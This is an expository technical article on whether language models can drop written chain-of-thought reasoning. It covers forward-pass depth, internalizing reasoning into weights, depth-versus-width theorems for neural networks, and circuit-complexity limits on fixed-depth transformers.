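# Can a language model answer without chain-of-thought? Distilling reasoning into weights, and trading depth for width

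## What happens in one forward pass, and what does a written chain of thought add?

A large language model is a program that predicts the next token in a text. A token is a word, part of a word, digit or punctuation mark. To write a reply, the model reads the text so far, predicts one token, appends it and repeats. Each prediction takes one run of the network, called a forward pass, so a reply of 500 tokens takes 500 forward passes.

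Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer, and read it back as input while they continue writing. This often makes answers better, but slower. In the multiplication and school-mathematics data compiled for *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (Deng, Prasad and colleagues, 2023), writing the steps increased the number of generated tokens 5-fold to 30-fold. This slowdown is why there is interest in moving the work of the chain into the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. The model would then give a direct answer, one with no reasoning text before it or within it. Whether that can work depends on how much a forward pass can do by itself.

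### Up and to the right

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. We can picture a transformer's computation as a grid, with a column for each token of the text and a row for each layer of the network, starting with the first layer at the bottom. Each cell holds a vector, which is a long list of numbers. A layer computes its whole row at once, in two steps. First, attention lets each column gather information from the row below, from its own cell and those of earlier columns. Then a small network reworks each column's vector separately. The model turns the top vector in the last column into a probability for every possible next token.

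Depth is the number of computing steps that must happen one after another. In a transformer, this is roughly the number of layers, which is 34 in Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, and 96 in the much larger GPT-3. Width is the amount of computing that happens side by side at one step, and it grows with larger layers or more columns. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a longer prompt therefore gives the model more room to work in parallel but no more sequential steps. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) uses a finer count, which allows each elementary operation only two inputs. By this count, a sum over T columns takes about log₂ T steps, so doubling the length of the text adds one step of depth to each such sum.

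Information inside the grid moves only up or to the right. What the top layers work out can reach the bottom layers only if the model picks a token and that token enters the bottom row as a new column. A diagram in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) made this point familiar.

A model can compute a lot before it outputs any token. *MicroLens* (2026) describes a viewer that translates the vector in each cell into its top-ranked words. In its example, Gemma-3-4B is told to think step by step about a question whose answer is Canberra. In the column of the question mark, "Canberra" ranks first from layer 25 upwards, well before the model writes "Australia" in its reasoning. A word readable in a cell need not be the source of the final answer, but the network had found the answer in a single pass through its layers.

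### What the written tokens add

Suppose the model writes T tokens of reasoning before it answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the computation as one large circuit made of copies of the same network, where each copy takes in the prompt and the outputs of all the earlier copies. If the network has L layers, the longest path to the first token of the answer runs through (T + 1) × L layers, compared with L layers without the reasoning. For Gemma-3-4B, 100 tokens of reasoning raise the limit from 34 layers in a row to 3,434. Every copy has the same weights, so the gain comes entirely from running the copies in sequence, which lets each one build on the finished results of earlier ones.

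A forward pass may compute thousands of numbers at the top layer, but only the one token chosen from them returns to the bottom layer as input. Later token positions can also use the vectors from earlier positions, but only in layers above the one that produced them.

The written tokens must also carry results from earlier passes. If a developer replaces the reasoning with a row of dots, the model gets extra columns to compute in, but the dots are the same whatever the earlier passes found, so He and colleagues class them as added width without added depth. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) proves, under standard conjectures of complexity theory, that written steps extend what a transformer can compute when they depend on earlier steps.

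A chain of thought can add depth, but not every chain is needed. Korbak and colleagues distinguish necessity, where a model cannot reach the answer without writing out its reasoning, from propensity, where it can but tends to write the reasoning anyway. The Canberra question looks like a case of propensity, and chains of that kind should be easy to drop. Answering directly is hard when the written steps did computation that the layers could not otherwise fit in.

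### Twelve times thirty-four

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, illustrate the difference with 12 × 34. Long multiplication splits this into 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360, then adds the two to get 408. A model that writes its steps produces "48 + 360" and can then use both numbers to produce 408. (Their models handle every number units first, because this makes the digits easier to predict.) A model that answers directly has to compute 48 and 360 inside the grid, or reach 408 another way, without writing any intermediate steps.

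Two models trained quite differently can give the same direct answer. The 2023 paper by Deng and colleagues distinguishes three arrangements, applied below to this product.

| Arrangement | What the model meets in training | What it writes in use |
|---|---|---|
| No chain of thought | Question and answer | 408 |
| Explicit chain of thought | Question, steps and answer | 48 + 360, then 408 |
| Implicit chain of thought | Question, steps and answer, with a method for doing without the steps later | 408 |

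The top and bottom rows look the same to a user. They differ because written steps serve two purposes, which Deng and colleagues separated in the 2024 paper. In training, the steps provide supervision. An example that contains 48 and 360 shows which intermediate results lead to 408, but if it contains only "408", the network has to learn them without that guidance. In use, the steps are a scratchpad where the network can write a result and read it back.

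Internalization trains a model on written chains of thought so that it can later answer without writing them. In the 2024 method, training begins with full chains and gradually removes their tokens. The hope is that the network's internal states can replace the written steps. By the count above, whether they can depends on depth, because the steps that used to spread over (T + 1) × L layers must now fit into the passes that produce the answer itself.

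Models that learn by imitation typically learn from worked steps. Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a good final answer. Korbak and colleagues describe this training as shaping the chain only through its contribution to that answer. Nobody supplies the steps, so the chain at first serves only as a scratchpad. It can later serve as training data if someone collects such chains and trains a model on them.

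### Same output, less time, same class of model

Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, give the idea a formal definition. Take a network with weights θ, and write h_θ(x) for its output on input x. Take also a slow procedure P that calls this network, usually many times, without changing its weights, and write P(h_θ)(x) for the result. A different set of weights θ′ internalizes the procedure if two conditions hold for every input x:

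- h_θ′(x) = P(h_θ)(x), so the outputs agree;
- computing h_θ′(x) takes less time than computing P(h_θ)(x).

To produce a chain of thought, P runs the network T times, appends each new token to the text, and keeps only the last token as the answer. If one run on a text of n tokens takes time r(n), P takes at least r(n) + r(n+1) + … + r(n+T−1). The internalized network runs once, so it takes r(n).

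Both sets of weights must belong to the same class of models, which in practice means they share an architecture. Tsilivis and colleagues use this requirement to distinguish internalization from distillation, the training of one model on the outputs or internal states of another. Distillation typically transfers a skill between different classes of models, for instance from a large teacher to a small student. It also need not reduce the number of steps. A small student trained on its teacher's written reasoning will normally write reasoning too, so it uses less compute per pass but about as many passes. A model can also internalize a slow procedure through distillation, by training on its own slower outputs. That procedure need not be a chain of thought. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959 and Google's AlphaGo Zero both learned from the results of a compute-intensive search over possible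 moves.

The definition requires a network to match the slow procedure's output on *every* input, even when that output is wrong. Trained networks seldom get that far. The transformers in the paper's experiments often matched the slow procedure on familiar inputs but did worse on inputs from a different distribution, so by the strict definition they had not internalized the procedure at all. In ordinary use, "internalized" covers such approximate cases.

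### "Thinking" off, and "a single forward pass"

Many current models offer a switch between a thinking mode, in which they reason in a separate block before the reply, and a mode without it. Scores from the second mode are not reliable measures of direct answering, because models can still reason in the visible reply. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on the competition problems of AIME 2024. With thinking on, the model averaged 11,394 tokens per reply and got 63% right. With thinking off, it got 24% right and still averaged 4,062 tokens, far more than it takes to state a number, because it left the reasoning block empty and reasoned in the visible reply. Across three sizes of Qwen3 and three sets of problems, another model acting as judge found reasoning in 92–100% of the replies written with thinking off.

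The sample prompt in the paper asks the model to reason step by step, so we should expect steps in its replies. Even the older non-reasoning baseline, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged 1,729 tokens on the same problems, and replies of that length seem too long to be direct answers. The terminology is also confusing, because Wang and colleagues use "implicit reasoning" for steps that appear in the visible reply, whereas an implicit chain of thought, in the 2023 sense, appears nowhere in the text.

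A cleaner test reads the model's preference among fixed options after one pass, before it has written anything. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, on the same questions in three ways: with this direct readout, with a written reply but no thinking, and with thinking. Only the direct readout is a single forward pass. Its results were used to sort questions for Jev, a commercial model that takes a situation, a question and a list of options, and always returns a probability for each option from one pass. Jev correctly answered 97.5% of the 646 questions that Qwen's direct readout got right and 74% of the 92 that it got wrong. Some drop was expected, since another single-pass model had already failed on those 92. But Jev's score on them suggests that when one model cannot answer a question in a single pass, another may be able to.

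The phrase "a single forward pass" is often inaccurate, because most answers are longer than one token. In the data of Deng and colleagues, the product of two nine-digit numbers takes 19 tokens, including the end marker, and the written steps take 246. A model that skips the steps still makes 19 passes, and each pass can read the digits already written. If the answer to 12 × 34 is written units first, the first digit needs only 2 × 4, and later passes can work out the harder digits. Tsilivis and colleagues describe the 2024 method as yielding a transformer that responds in a single forward pass, but this is strictly true only of one-token answers, not of multiplication. The grade-school word problems of GSM8K come close, with a median answer of one token plus the end marker.

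### Represent, learn, generalize

Claims that a model can or cannot do without its chain of thought often run three questions together.

1. Can the shortcut be represented? Some setting of the weights, in a network of the given size, must compute the answer without the written steps.
2. Can it be learned? Training must find such a setting, from a feasible amount of data and computing.
3. Does it generalize? The shortcut must still give the right answer on inputs unlike those in training.

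Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the next. Tsilivis and colleagues trained small transformers to track a running total that wraps round like the hours on a clock. Training on questions and final answers alone failed. Networks of the same design often succeeded when training started with written steps and gradually removed them, so weights that could produce a direct answer existed, but training on answers alone had not found them. Many of the successful networks then did worse when the researchers skewed the totals, although the rule for adding had not changed.

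## Why can a shallow network need exponentially more width than a deep one?

If size did not matter, no network would need more than one hidden layer. Such a network can store the answers to a finite list of questions as a lookup table, with one hidden unit for each entry. In 1989, George Cybenko and others proved the universal approximation theorem, which states that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain as closely as desired, provided the layer is wide enough.

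The width can be enormous. A table of the products of two-digit numbers has 90 × 90 = 8,100 entries, and one for nine-digit numbers has about 8.1 × 10¹⁷. Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, point out that the width needed for universal approximation can likewise grow exponentially with the number of inputs. So we need to know how much extra width makes up for a given loss of depth.

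Most theorems comparing depth and width concern plain feedforward networks, which have no attention and no tokens. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed nonlinear function. The most common choice is the ReLU, σ(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A hidden layer is a row of these units between input and output. The network's output is a weighted sum of the values in the last hidden layer.

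### Folding a line twenty times

Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, gave an example that needs only school algebra. It starts from the tent map, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back again:

- f(x) = 2x for x between 0 and ½;
- f(x) = 2(1 − x) for x between ½ and 1.

Two ReLU units are enough to compute f on this interval, because f(x) = 2σ(x) − 4σ(x − ½). The first unit gives a slope of 2. The second switches on at ½ and changes the slope to −2.

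Feeding the output of f into a second copy of f gives f(f(x)). As x goes from 0 to ½, f(x) rises from 0 to 1, so f(f(x)) forms a complete tent. As x goes from ½ to 1, f(x) falls from 1 to 0, so f(f(x)) forms the tent again in reverse. The result has four straight pieces, with peaks at ¼ and ¾. Each further copy doubles the number of pieces, so k copies give a sawtooth with 2ᵏ pieces, using k hidden layers of two units each. For k = 20, that is 40 units and 1,048,576 pieces.

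In a network with one hidden layer, each ReLU unit bends at a single point, and a sum of straight lines is straight between bends. A layer of m units therefore produces at most m + 1 pieces. *On the Expressive Power of Neural Networks* (Holstermann, 2023) confirms that this is the exact maximum. The sawtooth for k = 20 has 1,048,575 bends between 0 and 1, so a single hidden layer needs at least that many units to reproduce it.

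If one function has a pieces and another has b, their sum has at most a + b pieces, but feeding one into the other can give a × b. Adding units to a layer therefore adds pieces, while adding layers can multiply them, so a shallow network can need exponentially more width to produce as many pieces as a deep one.

Telgarsky used a counting argument to rule out the possibility that a shallow network could come close to the sawtooth without copying every bend. Take n = 2²⁰ evenly spaced points, with point i at i/2²⁰, starting from i = 0. The sawtooth equals 0 at every even i and 1 at every odd i. Another network classifies a point correctly if its output is at least ½ when i is odd and below ½ when i is even.

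1. If the network's output has p straight pieces, it divides the line into at most 2p intervals, with the same answer throughout each interval.
2. Intervals with one or two points can account for at most 4p points altogether.
3. The other n − 4p or more points lie in intervals with at least three points. Odd and even alternate there, so at least a third of the answers are wrong.

The error rate is therefore at least (n − 4p)/3n. A network with one hidden layer of 131,071 units computes a function with at most 131,072 pieces, so it misclassifies at least a sixth of the points, while the deep network classifies them all correctly with 40 units.

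Networks of intermediate depth need far fewer units than this comparison suggests. A layer of w units can produce a zigzag of w equal pieces between 0 and 1, so stacking l such layers gives wˡ pieces. Each of the following networks can compute the same sawtooth.

| Hidden layers | Units per layer | Total units |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 40 |
| 10 | 4 | 40 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 |
| 4 | 32 | 128 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
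| 1 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

Cutting the depth from 20 layers to 10 takes no extra units, but cutting it from two to one takes 512 times as many. These sizes are close to the smallest possible, since Holstermann's formula gives a minimum of 2,046 units for two hidden layers. So even for a function chosen to favour depth, the number of extra units needed to replace removed layers depends heavily on how many layers remain.

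The example also depends on the sawtooth being very steep. Its slope is 2²⁰, so moving x by a millionth can change the output from 0 to 1. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) proves that the advantage of depth disappears if we measure a network's size by a norm of its weights instead of its number of units, because the doubling at each layer makes the norm grow exponentially. The encoding of the input matters too. At the chosen points, the sawtooth's value depends only on whether i is odd, so a network that received i as 20 binary digits could just copy the last one.

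In *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (2016), Telgarsky extended the result to inputs with any number of coordinates and to many kinds of unit. For every k, there is a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units that no network with at most k layers and 2ᵏ units can approximate to an average error below 1/64. For k = 20, the deep network has 24,012 units, and a network with at most 20 layers cannot approximate it that closely even with a million units.

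Holstermann found a sharper version for networks that take a single real number as input. Some networks with L² layers of three units each compute functions that a network with L layers cannot approximate to within an average error of 1/9 unless its width is at least 3ᴸ⁻¹ − 1. With L = 34, the number of layers in Gemma-3-4B, the deep network has 1,156 layers of three units, while the shallow one needs 34 layers of about 5.6 quadrillion units each. A written chain of thought can add that much depth, but the result does not directly apply to Gemma, which is a transformer and takes more than one number as input.

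### What one extra layer can do

Telgarsky's theorems compare very different depths. Eldan and Shamir found an exponential gap between networks with one hidden layer and networks with two. (They call these 2-layer and 3-layer networks, because they count the output.)

The input is a list of d numbers, treated as a point in d-dimensional space, and the function to compute depends almost entirely on the point's distance from the origin. In a network with two hidden layers, the first layer approximates the square of each coordinate, the squares add up to the squared distance, and the second layer applies a function of that one number. The required width grows roughly as d to the power 4.75, which is polynomial. With one hidden layer, the mean squared error stays above a fixed constant unless the width is exponential in d.

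A unit in the first hidden layer responds to one weighted sum of the coordinates, so its output varies along only one direction. The proof breaks functions down into waves and shows that each unit can contribute only waves that run close to its own direction. The target function contains rapid waves equally in all directions. The share of these directions that one unit covers shrinks exponentially as d grows, so covering them all takes exponentially many units. The result holds for virtually every kind of unit in use and for weights of any size.

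This argument works only if the target oscillates, and critics have questioned how far results about such functions apply to ordinary tasks. Safran, Reichman and Valiant (2024), in *Depth Separations in Neural Networks*, note that many known separations rely on contrived settings with complicated distributions. They constructed a function whose slope stays bounded as d grows, with inputs inside a ball of radius 1. A network with one hidden layer needs exponential width or exponentially large weights to get its error below 0.05, while one with two hidden layers of polynomial size can approximate the function as closely as desired.

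This removes the steep slopes, but the function is still artificial. It depends on whether the number of positions where two bit strings both have a one is odd, and most of the inputs lie close to a set of exponentially many isolated points. By contrast, Safran and colleagues cite a result that, for inputs spread evenly over a cube, one hidden layer of polynomial width can approximate every function of bounded slope to any fixed accuracy.

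### Parity: half a million parts or twenty

How much extra width a shallow network needs also depends on what its units can compute. A simple example is parity, which is whether the number of ones in a set of bits is odd or even.

Suppose the only parts are AND and OR gates, and each bit is also available in negated form. A two-level formula for "odd" consists of AND terms joined by a single OR. If a term left out any bit, it would accept both odd and even strings, because flipping that bit changes the parity. Every term must therefore fix all the bits, so it accepts exactly one string. Half of the 2²⁰ strings of 20 bits are odd, so the formula needs 2¹⁹ = 524,288 terms.

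More levels make the formula much smaller. A tree can combine the bits in pairs, checking each time whether exactly one of the two is on. For 20 bits this takes 19 checks arranged in five rounds, and each check uses three gates. But the number of rounds must grow with the number of bits. Eldan and Shamir cite Johan Håstad's classical result that AND/OR circuits of any fixed depth need more than polynomial size to compute parity.

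Threshold units remove the difficulty, because one hidden layer of 20 such units can compute the parity of 20 bits. A threshold unit outputs 1 if the sum of its inputs reaches a set level, and 0 otherwise. Unit 1 switches on when at least one bit is on, unit 2 when at least two are on, and so on up to unit 20. The output adds the odd-numbered units and subtracts the even-numbered ones. With three bits on, the first three units are active and the output is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. With four bits on, it is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0. This works because each unit tests how many bits are on, and that number has only 21 possible values.

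Parity is therefore hard for shallow circuits of AND and OR gates but easy for shallow neural networks. Whether a task "needs depth" depends on which operations count as one step. A transformer's attention, for example, can also add up information from many positions in one step. The existence of these 20 units doesn't mean that training would find them.

### Trading width for depth

Replacing depth with width can require exponentially many units. But Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved in *Width is Less Important than Depth in ReLU Neural Networks* that a narrow, deep network can approximate any wide one without an exponential increase in parameters.

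A network with d inputs, L layers and n units per layer has roughly n²L parameters. A narrow network of width about 5d can approximate it with roughly n²L² parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the parameter count grows by about a factor of L. The approximation holds on all but a small fraction of inputs, and the construction can require very large weights. If the weights must stay small, the number of parameters grows by a further polynomial factor.

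The narrow network rounds all the values in a layer of the wide network and joins their binary digits end to end into one long number, which it carries forward. To imitate each of the wide network's units in turn, it extracts one value at a time, multiplies it by the right weight and adds it to a running total. It extracts the digits with Telgarsky's triangle function, the same tent map that produced the sawtooth.

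Vardi and colleagues conclude that depth matters more than width for what a network can express. They compare networks by parameter count, and comparing them by running time gives a very different result. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a network with 10 layers of 1,000 units has 10 million parameters, while the narrow network that approximates it has 100 million parameters and about 100 million layers, so it would answer far more slowly. Internalizing a chain of thought aims to do the opposite and replace depth with width, which can require an exponentially larger network.

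### Few functions, and perhaps unlearnable ones

These separations all concern specially chosen functions. Telgarsky listed this as a weakness of his 2015 result, which covers only a sparse family of functions. In 2016 he also studied random labels as a stand-in for a typical function. When there are enough labelled points compared with the number of parameters and layers, a network of any given design almost always gets at least a quarter of them wrong. Small networks, whether deep or shallow, therefore can't compute most functions.

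The theorems also don't cover the depths that matter most in practice. Vardi and colleagues note that, beyond depth 4, known barriers in complexity theory make it hard to prove a separation between two fixed depths. Eldan and Shamir's theorem has no counterpart that compares a 34-layer network with a 68-layer one.

Another doubt is whether training can exploit the advantage of depth at all. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, studied this with fractals. In a simple one-dimensional case, we start with an interval and remove its middle, then remove the middle of each remaining part, and so on for n rounds. This leaves 2ⁿ small intervals separated by gaps of many sizes. The network must tell whether a point lies in an interval or a gap.

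A deep network can fold the two halves onto each other and treat them as one, once per round. For n = 20, the construction takes 41 layers of 10 units. A shallow network needs exponential width to classify every point correctly, but a narrower one may still do well if most of the gap points come from the large gaps of the first rounds, because it can find only those gaps and ignore the rest. If most come from the smallest gaps, it will barely do better than guessing.

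Malach and Shalev-Shwartz proved, for one such fractal distribution, that training is likely to fail when the points concentrate on the fine details, even for deep networks that could represent the answer perfectly. Their result is for gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error. They conjecture more generally that if shallow networks cannot approximate a task at all, gradient descent cannot learn it with deep networks either.

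If the conjecture is right, trained networks should rarely contain functions like the sawtooth, and much of what a deep network has learned should have a fairly good shallow approximation. That is encouraging for internalization, but the approximation may still be much less accurate than the deep network. The conjecture also covers only learning from inputs and final labels, so it leaves open what a model could learn from written steps.

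### Early attempts to copy deep networks into shallow ones

Before Telgarsky's papers, Ba and Caruana (2013) tried trading depth for width in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* They trained networks with one hidden layer to imitate deep ones on TIMIT, a set of speech recordings used to test recognition of individual speech sounds.

Trained on the correct labels, a shallow network with 8,000 hidden units had an error rate of 23.1%. A network with three hidden layers and about the same number of parameters, 12 million, had an error rate of 21.9%. Widening the shallow network to 400,000 units did not reduce its error rate, which was 23.6%.

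Ba and Caruana then trained nine deep convolutional networks and averaged their scores for each possible sound. (A convolutional layer applies the same small pattern detector at many positions.) They trained the shallow networks on the same recordings, but with these averages as targets instead of the labels. The 8,000-unit network's error fell to 21.6%, about the same as the three-layer network's. The 400,000-unit network's error was 20.0%, compared with 19.5% for a single deep convolutional network, but it had 180 million parameters and the deep network had 13 million. The test set had only 24 speakers, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

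Suitable weights for the shallow network therefore existed, but training on labels had not found them. The teacher's scores gave the student much more information about each example because they covered all 183 categories, while a label only identifies the correct one. Ba and Caruana concluded that depth may make learning easier without always being essential.

Their results on images were weaker. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the shallow student needed a convolutional layer and about 70 million parameters, and its error rate was still 14.2%, compared with 11.0% for its teacher. *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?* (Urban, Geras and colleagues, 2016) repeated this test with a stronger teacher and tighter limits on size. The teacher combined 16 networks, each with eight convolutional layers, and classified 93.8% of the test images correctly.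 An automatic search chose the training settings for every type of student, to reduce the chance that poor settings caused a poor result.

| Student network | Accuracy with 1 million parameters | Accuracy with 31.6 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No convolutional layer, one hidden layer | 65.8% | 70.2% |
| One convolutional layer | 84.5% | 87.7% |
| Two convolutional layers | 87.9% | 90.3% |
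| Three convolutional layers | 90.7% | 92.3% |
| Four convolutional layers | 91.3% | 92.6% |

The smallest student with two convolutional layers slightly outperformed the largest with one, which was thirty times its size. Adding layers without convolution did not make up for missing convolutional layers either. The best student without convolution had two hidden layers and reached 74.3%, and one with five hidden layers did worse. As with parity, the kind of operation mattered as well as the number of steps.

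These failures don't prove that no suitable weights exist. Urban and colleagues acknowledge that a shallow network might fail only because they did not train it well enough, and universal approximation guarantees success only when width is unlimited. The teachers were deeper than necessary, though. The best single teacher had eight convolutional layers and scored 92.8%. A student with four came within 0.2 points of that score, while the best student with one fell about five points short.

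## Do transformers face the same trade between depth and width?

The theorems above are about feedforward networks with a fixed number of inputs, but a transformer handles texts of many lengths with the same weights. So theorists usually fix the number of layers, let the length n of the text grow, and ask which problems the model can still solve.

### A ceiling on fixed depth

Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, compare transformers with circuits, because both work in a fixed number of parallel stages. A circuit is a set of logic gates wired together without loops. Each circuit takes a fixed number of input bits, so a problem with inputs of every length needs a family of circuits, one for each n. A problem belongs to the class TC0 if some family solves it under these conditions:

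- The number of gates grows at most polynomially, which means no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³.
- The depth, which is the longest path from an input to the output, stays below one limit for all n.
- The gates are NOT, AND, OR and MAJORITY, and all except NOT can take any number of inputs. A MAJORITY gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1.

MAJORITY gates can simulate the threshold units that computed parity in one hidden layer, so parity is in TC0. Removing MAJORITY gates from TC0 leaves AC0, and Håstad's result shows that parity is not in AC0.

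A transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0. Each layer multiplies numbers, adds them up across columns, divides to turn attention scores into weights, and passes the result through a small network. Threshold circuits can do all of this in constant depth. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) computes a weighted sum with a circuit that does all the multiplications in parallel and then adds the products. If one layer takes at most c levels of gates, L layers take at most cL, however long the text is.

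The proof assumes that the model stores each number with about log n bits, which is enough to count n positions. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) traces how theorists proved the limit first for simplified attention and then for the softmax attention that models actually use. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extended it to far higher precision than is practical.

If the number of bits stays constant, transformers can solve even fewer problems. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model that rounds after every addition can then solve only problems in AC0, so it fails at parity once the input is long enough. With three significant decimal digits, for example, 1,000 + 1 rounds back to 1,000, so a running count can't get past 1,000.

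Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that a fixed-depth transformer stays in TC0 even if its width, or the number of blank tokens added to its input, grows polynomially with n. Blank tokens can still help within TC0, and *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) shows that enough of them let a fixed-depth transformer simulate any TC0 circuit. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) adds that with this padding, further width makes no difference, and only the model's precision determines whether it reaches AC0 or TC0. Replacing chain-of-thought with blank tokens can therefore bring a fixed-depth transformer up to TC0 but not beyond it.

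TC0 contains many problems, though, including the multiplication of two n-digit numbers. So this theory doesn't rule out a fixed-depth transformer computing 12 × 34, or the product of two nine-digit numbers, without written steps.

### Five cups

One problem that is probably outside TC0 is deciding whether five cups in a row return to their original order after n instructions, each of which rearranges them. Li and colleagues rely on a 1986 theorem by Barrington, which shows that this problem is as hard as any in NC1. NC1 is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits with two-input gates can solve in depth proportional to log n. If a fixed-depth transformer could solve the cup problem for every n, TC0 and NC1 would therefore be the same class. Complexity theorists widely conjecture that the two differ, but nobody has proved it.

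A running total that wraps round like a clock is easier, because the order of the numbers does not matter. The model can count how often each number occurs and compute the total from the counts. The order of the cup instructions does matter, but for four cups or fewer there is still a shallow algebraic shortcut. Five is the smallest number of cups for which none is known.

### How long must the chain be?

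A written chain of thought lets a fixed-depth transformer solve problems outside TC0, but only if the chain is long enough. The results in the table apply to transformers with about log n bits of precision.

| Written steps for an input of length n | What a fixed-depth transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to n | All regular languages, including the five cups |
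| Polynomial in n | All problems in P, and no others |

A logarithmic chain adds nothing because a circuit can try every possible chain at once. Suppose the chain has T tokens, each of them 0 or 1. The circuit contains a copy of the model for each of the 2ᵀ possible chains, checks which chain the model would have written, and outputs that chain's answer. If T = log₂ n, there are only n chains to try, so the circuit's size stays polynomial and its depth stays constant. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* had earlier proved a slightly weaker bound, that such models stay within L, the problems solvable with memory proportional to log n.

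This argument replaces a chain with width alone, but the resulting circuit would be too large to build. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible chains of ten tokens, even though that number is still polynomial in n.

A chain of n steps is enough for every regular language, meaning any set of inputs that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognize in one pass from left to right. For five cups, the machine needs 120 states, one for each possible arrangement. The transformer writes down the current arrangement after each instruction, so each forward pass only has to combine the previous arrangement with the next instruction.

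P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. To show how a chain of thought can solve these problems, Li and colleagues have the model evaluate a circuit one gate at a time. The encoding of each position specifies a gate and where its two inputs come from. Attention fetches the two values, the small network computes the gate's output, and the model writes that output as the next token. Each new value starts again at the bottom layer, so the circuit can be deeper than the model. Li and colleagues allow a different model for each input length, which gives a slightly larger class than P. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* uses one model for all lengths and obtains exactly P, with small changes to the standard attention and normalization.

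The results on what these chains can compute are proven, but the claim that a model without a chain cannot compute the same things usually rests on a conjecture. For regular languages, the conjecture is that TC0 differs from NC1, and for polynomial chains, it is that TC0 differs from P. No conjecture is needed if the model's numbers have a constant number of bits. Parity is a regular language, so a chain of n steps can compute it, while Li and colleagues proved that such a model without a chain can only compute functions in AC0, which does not include parity.

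They also trained small transformers in three ways. One group learned from final answers alone and another from written chains. A third received the intermediate results as targets at each position but could not read them back. On permutations of five objects, accuracy without a chain mostly stayed around 20%, the same as guessing among the five, even for models trained with the intermediate results. Models with a chain solved the task once they had more than a few layers. On addition modulo 7, shallow models trained with the intermediate results did well at moderate lengths without a chain, which fits the theory.

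### A lower bound without a conjecture

*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proves a limit for transformers with about log n bits of precision, without relying on any conjecture. In the task it uses, the prompt contains L lookup tables. The model looks up a starting value in one table, uses the result to look up a value in the next, and continues through all L tables. The tables appear in reverse order, so the one needed last comes first. Columns receive information only from earlier columns, so those that hold this table have no information about which of their entries will be needed.

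For every fixed L, a transformer with L + 1 layers can solve the task with a size that grows only as a power of log n, while one with L layers needs a size that grows as a power of n, which is exponentially more. A single layer is enough if the model writes out its L lookups as a chain of thought. The theorem proves a gap between each fixed depth and the next, whereas proofs for feedforward networks cover only the first few layers.

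The gap appears only for extraordinarily long prompts. Chen and colleagues measure size as the number of attention heads, times the dimension of each head, times the bits per number. Their theorem rules out L layers if this product is at most n to the power 1/2⁴ᴸ, where n is the number of tokens in the prompt. For two layers the power is 1/256, so if the product is 10,000, the theorem applies only to prompts of at least 10¹⁰²⁴ tokens.

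The proof also requires that columns cannot look ahead. An encoder, a transformer in which every column sees the whole text, solves the task with about log L layers. Chen and colleagues explain that proving a comparable bound for encoders would imply a breakthrough in circuit complexity.

### What log n layers can do

A written chain handles the cups one instruction at a time, but a network can also merge neighbouring instructions. Two successive rearrangements combine into one, so eight instructions become four, then two, then one in three rounds, and n instructions take about log₂ n rounds. The method works for every regular language, because each input symbol is a rule for turning old states into new ones, and two successive rules also combine into one.

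Merrill and Sabharwal turned this idea into a transformer with 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers for an input of n symbols, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. An input of 1,000 symbols takes 45 layers, and one of a million takes 85. They also gave a version that reuses the same block of eight layers in every round, so one set of weights can handle inputs of any length by running the block more times for longer ones.

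A transformer can use the same doubling to determine whether a path connects two points in a graph, which is a network of points (vertices) joined by lines (edges). Two vertices are at most two steps apart if some midpoint is at most one step from each, at most four steps apart if some midpoint is at most two steps from each, and so on. For a graph of n vertices, this takes 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 18 layers. It also takes n³ blank tokens, because the model checks every possible midpoint of every pair at once. A graph of 128 vertices therefore needs only 32 layers of depth but about 2.1 million blank tokens of width.

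A transformer whose depth grows as log n can therefore solve problems that a chain of log n written steps cannot, if the usual conjectures hold. An extra round of layers updates the vectors in all the columns, whereas a written step passes on only one token. A chain of polynomial length can solve even the hardest problems in P, such as evaluating an arbitrary circuit, which log n layers cannot do if another widely held conjecture is true.

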